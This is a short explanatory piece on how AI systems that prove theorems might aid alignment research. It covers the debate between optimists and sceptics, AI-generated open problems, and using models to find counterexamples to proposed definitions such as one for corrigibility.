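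By 2026 AI was proving major theorems, and researchers disagreed about how much this would help with alignment. Optimists argued that AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research. They thought this would allow people, for a period, to prove more about AI systems than before, provided somebody built tools for turning safety questions into formal ones. Sceptics replied that few well-defined problems would affect AI risk much if solved, and that the main thing missing was concepts. Both sides thought that stating problems was a serious bottleneck, but the sceptics doubted that better tools would remove it.

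AI can help write the questions too. Levine's collection grew out of more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT generated while he was writing his survey. But someone still has to judge whether each problem is worth solving. Levine describes how a tool for proving inequalities might produce a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than its user intended. In alignment, that mistake could lead people to trust a system they shouldn't.

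AI systems that do mathematics could be more useful for testing definitions than for proving theorems about them. A model that looked for counterexamples as soon as someone proposed a definition might have found the flaw in Harms's formula for corrigibility the same day. Researchers could then discard bad definitions much faster, but they would still have to decide whether a definition that passed was the one they wanted.
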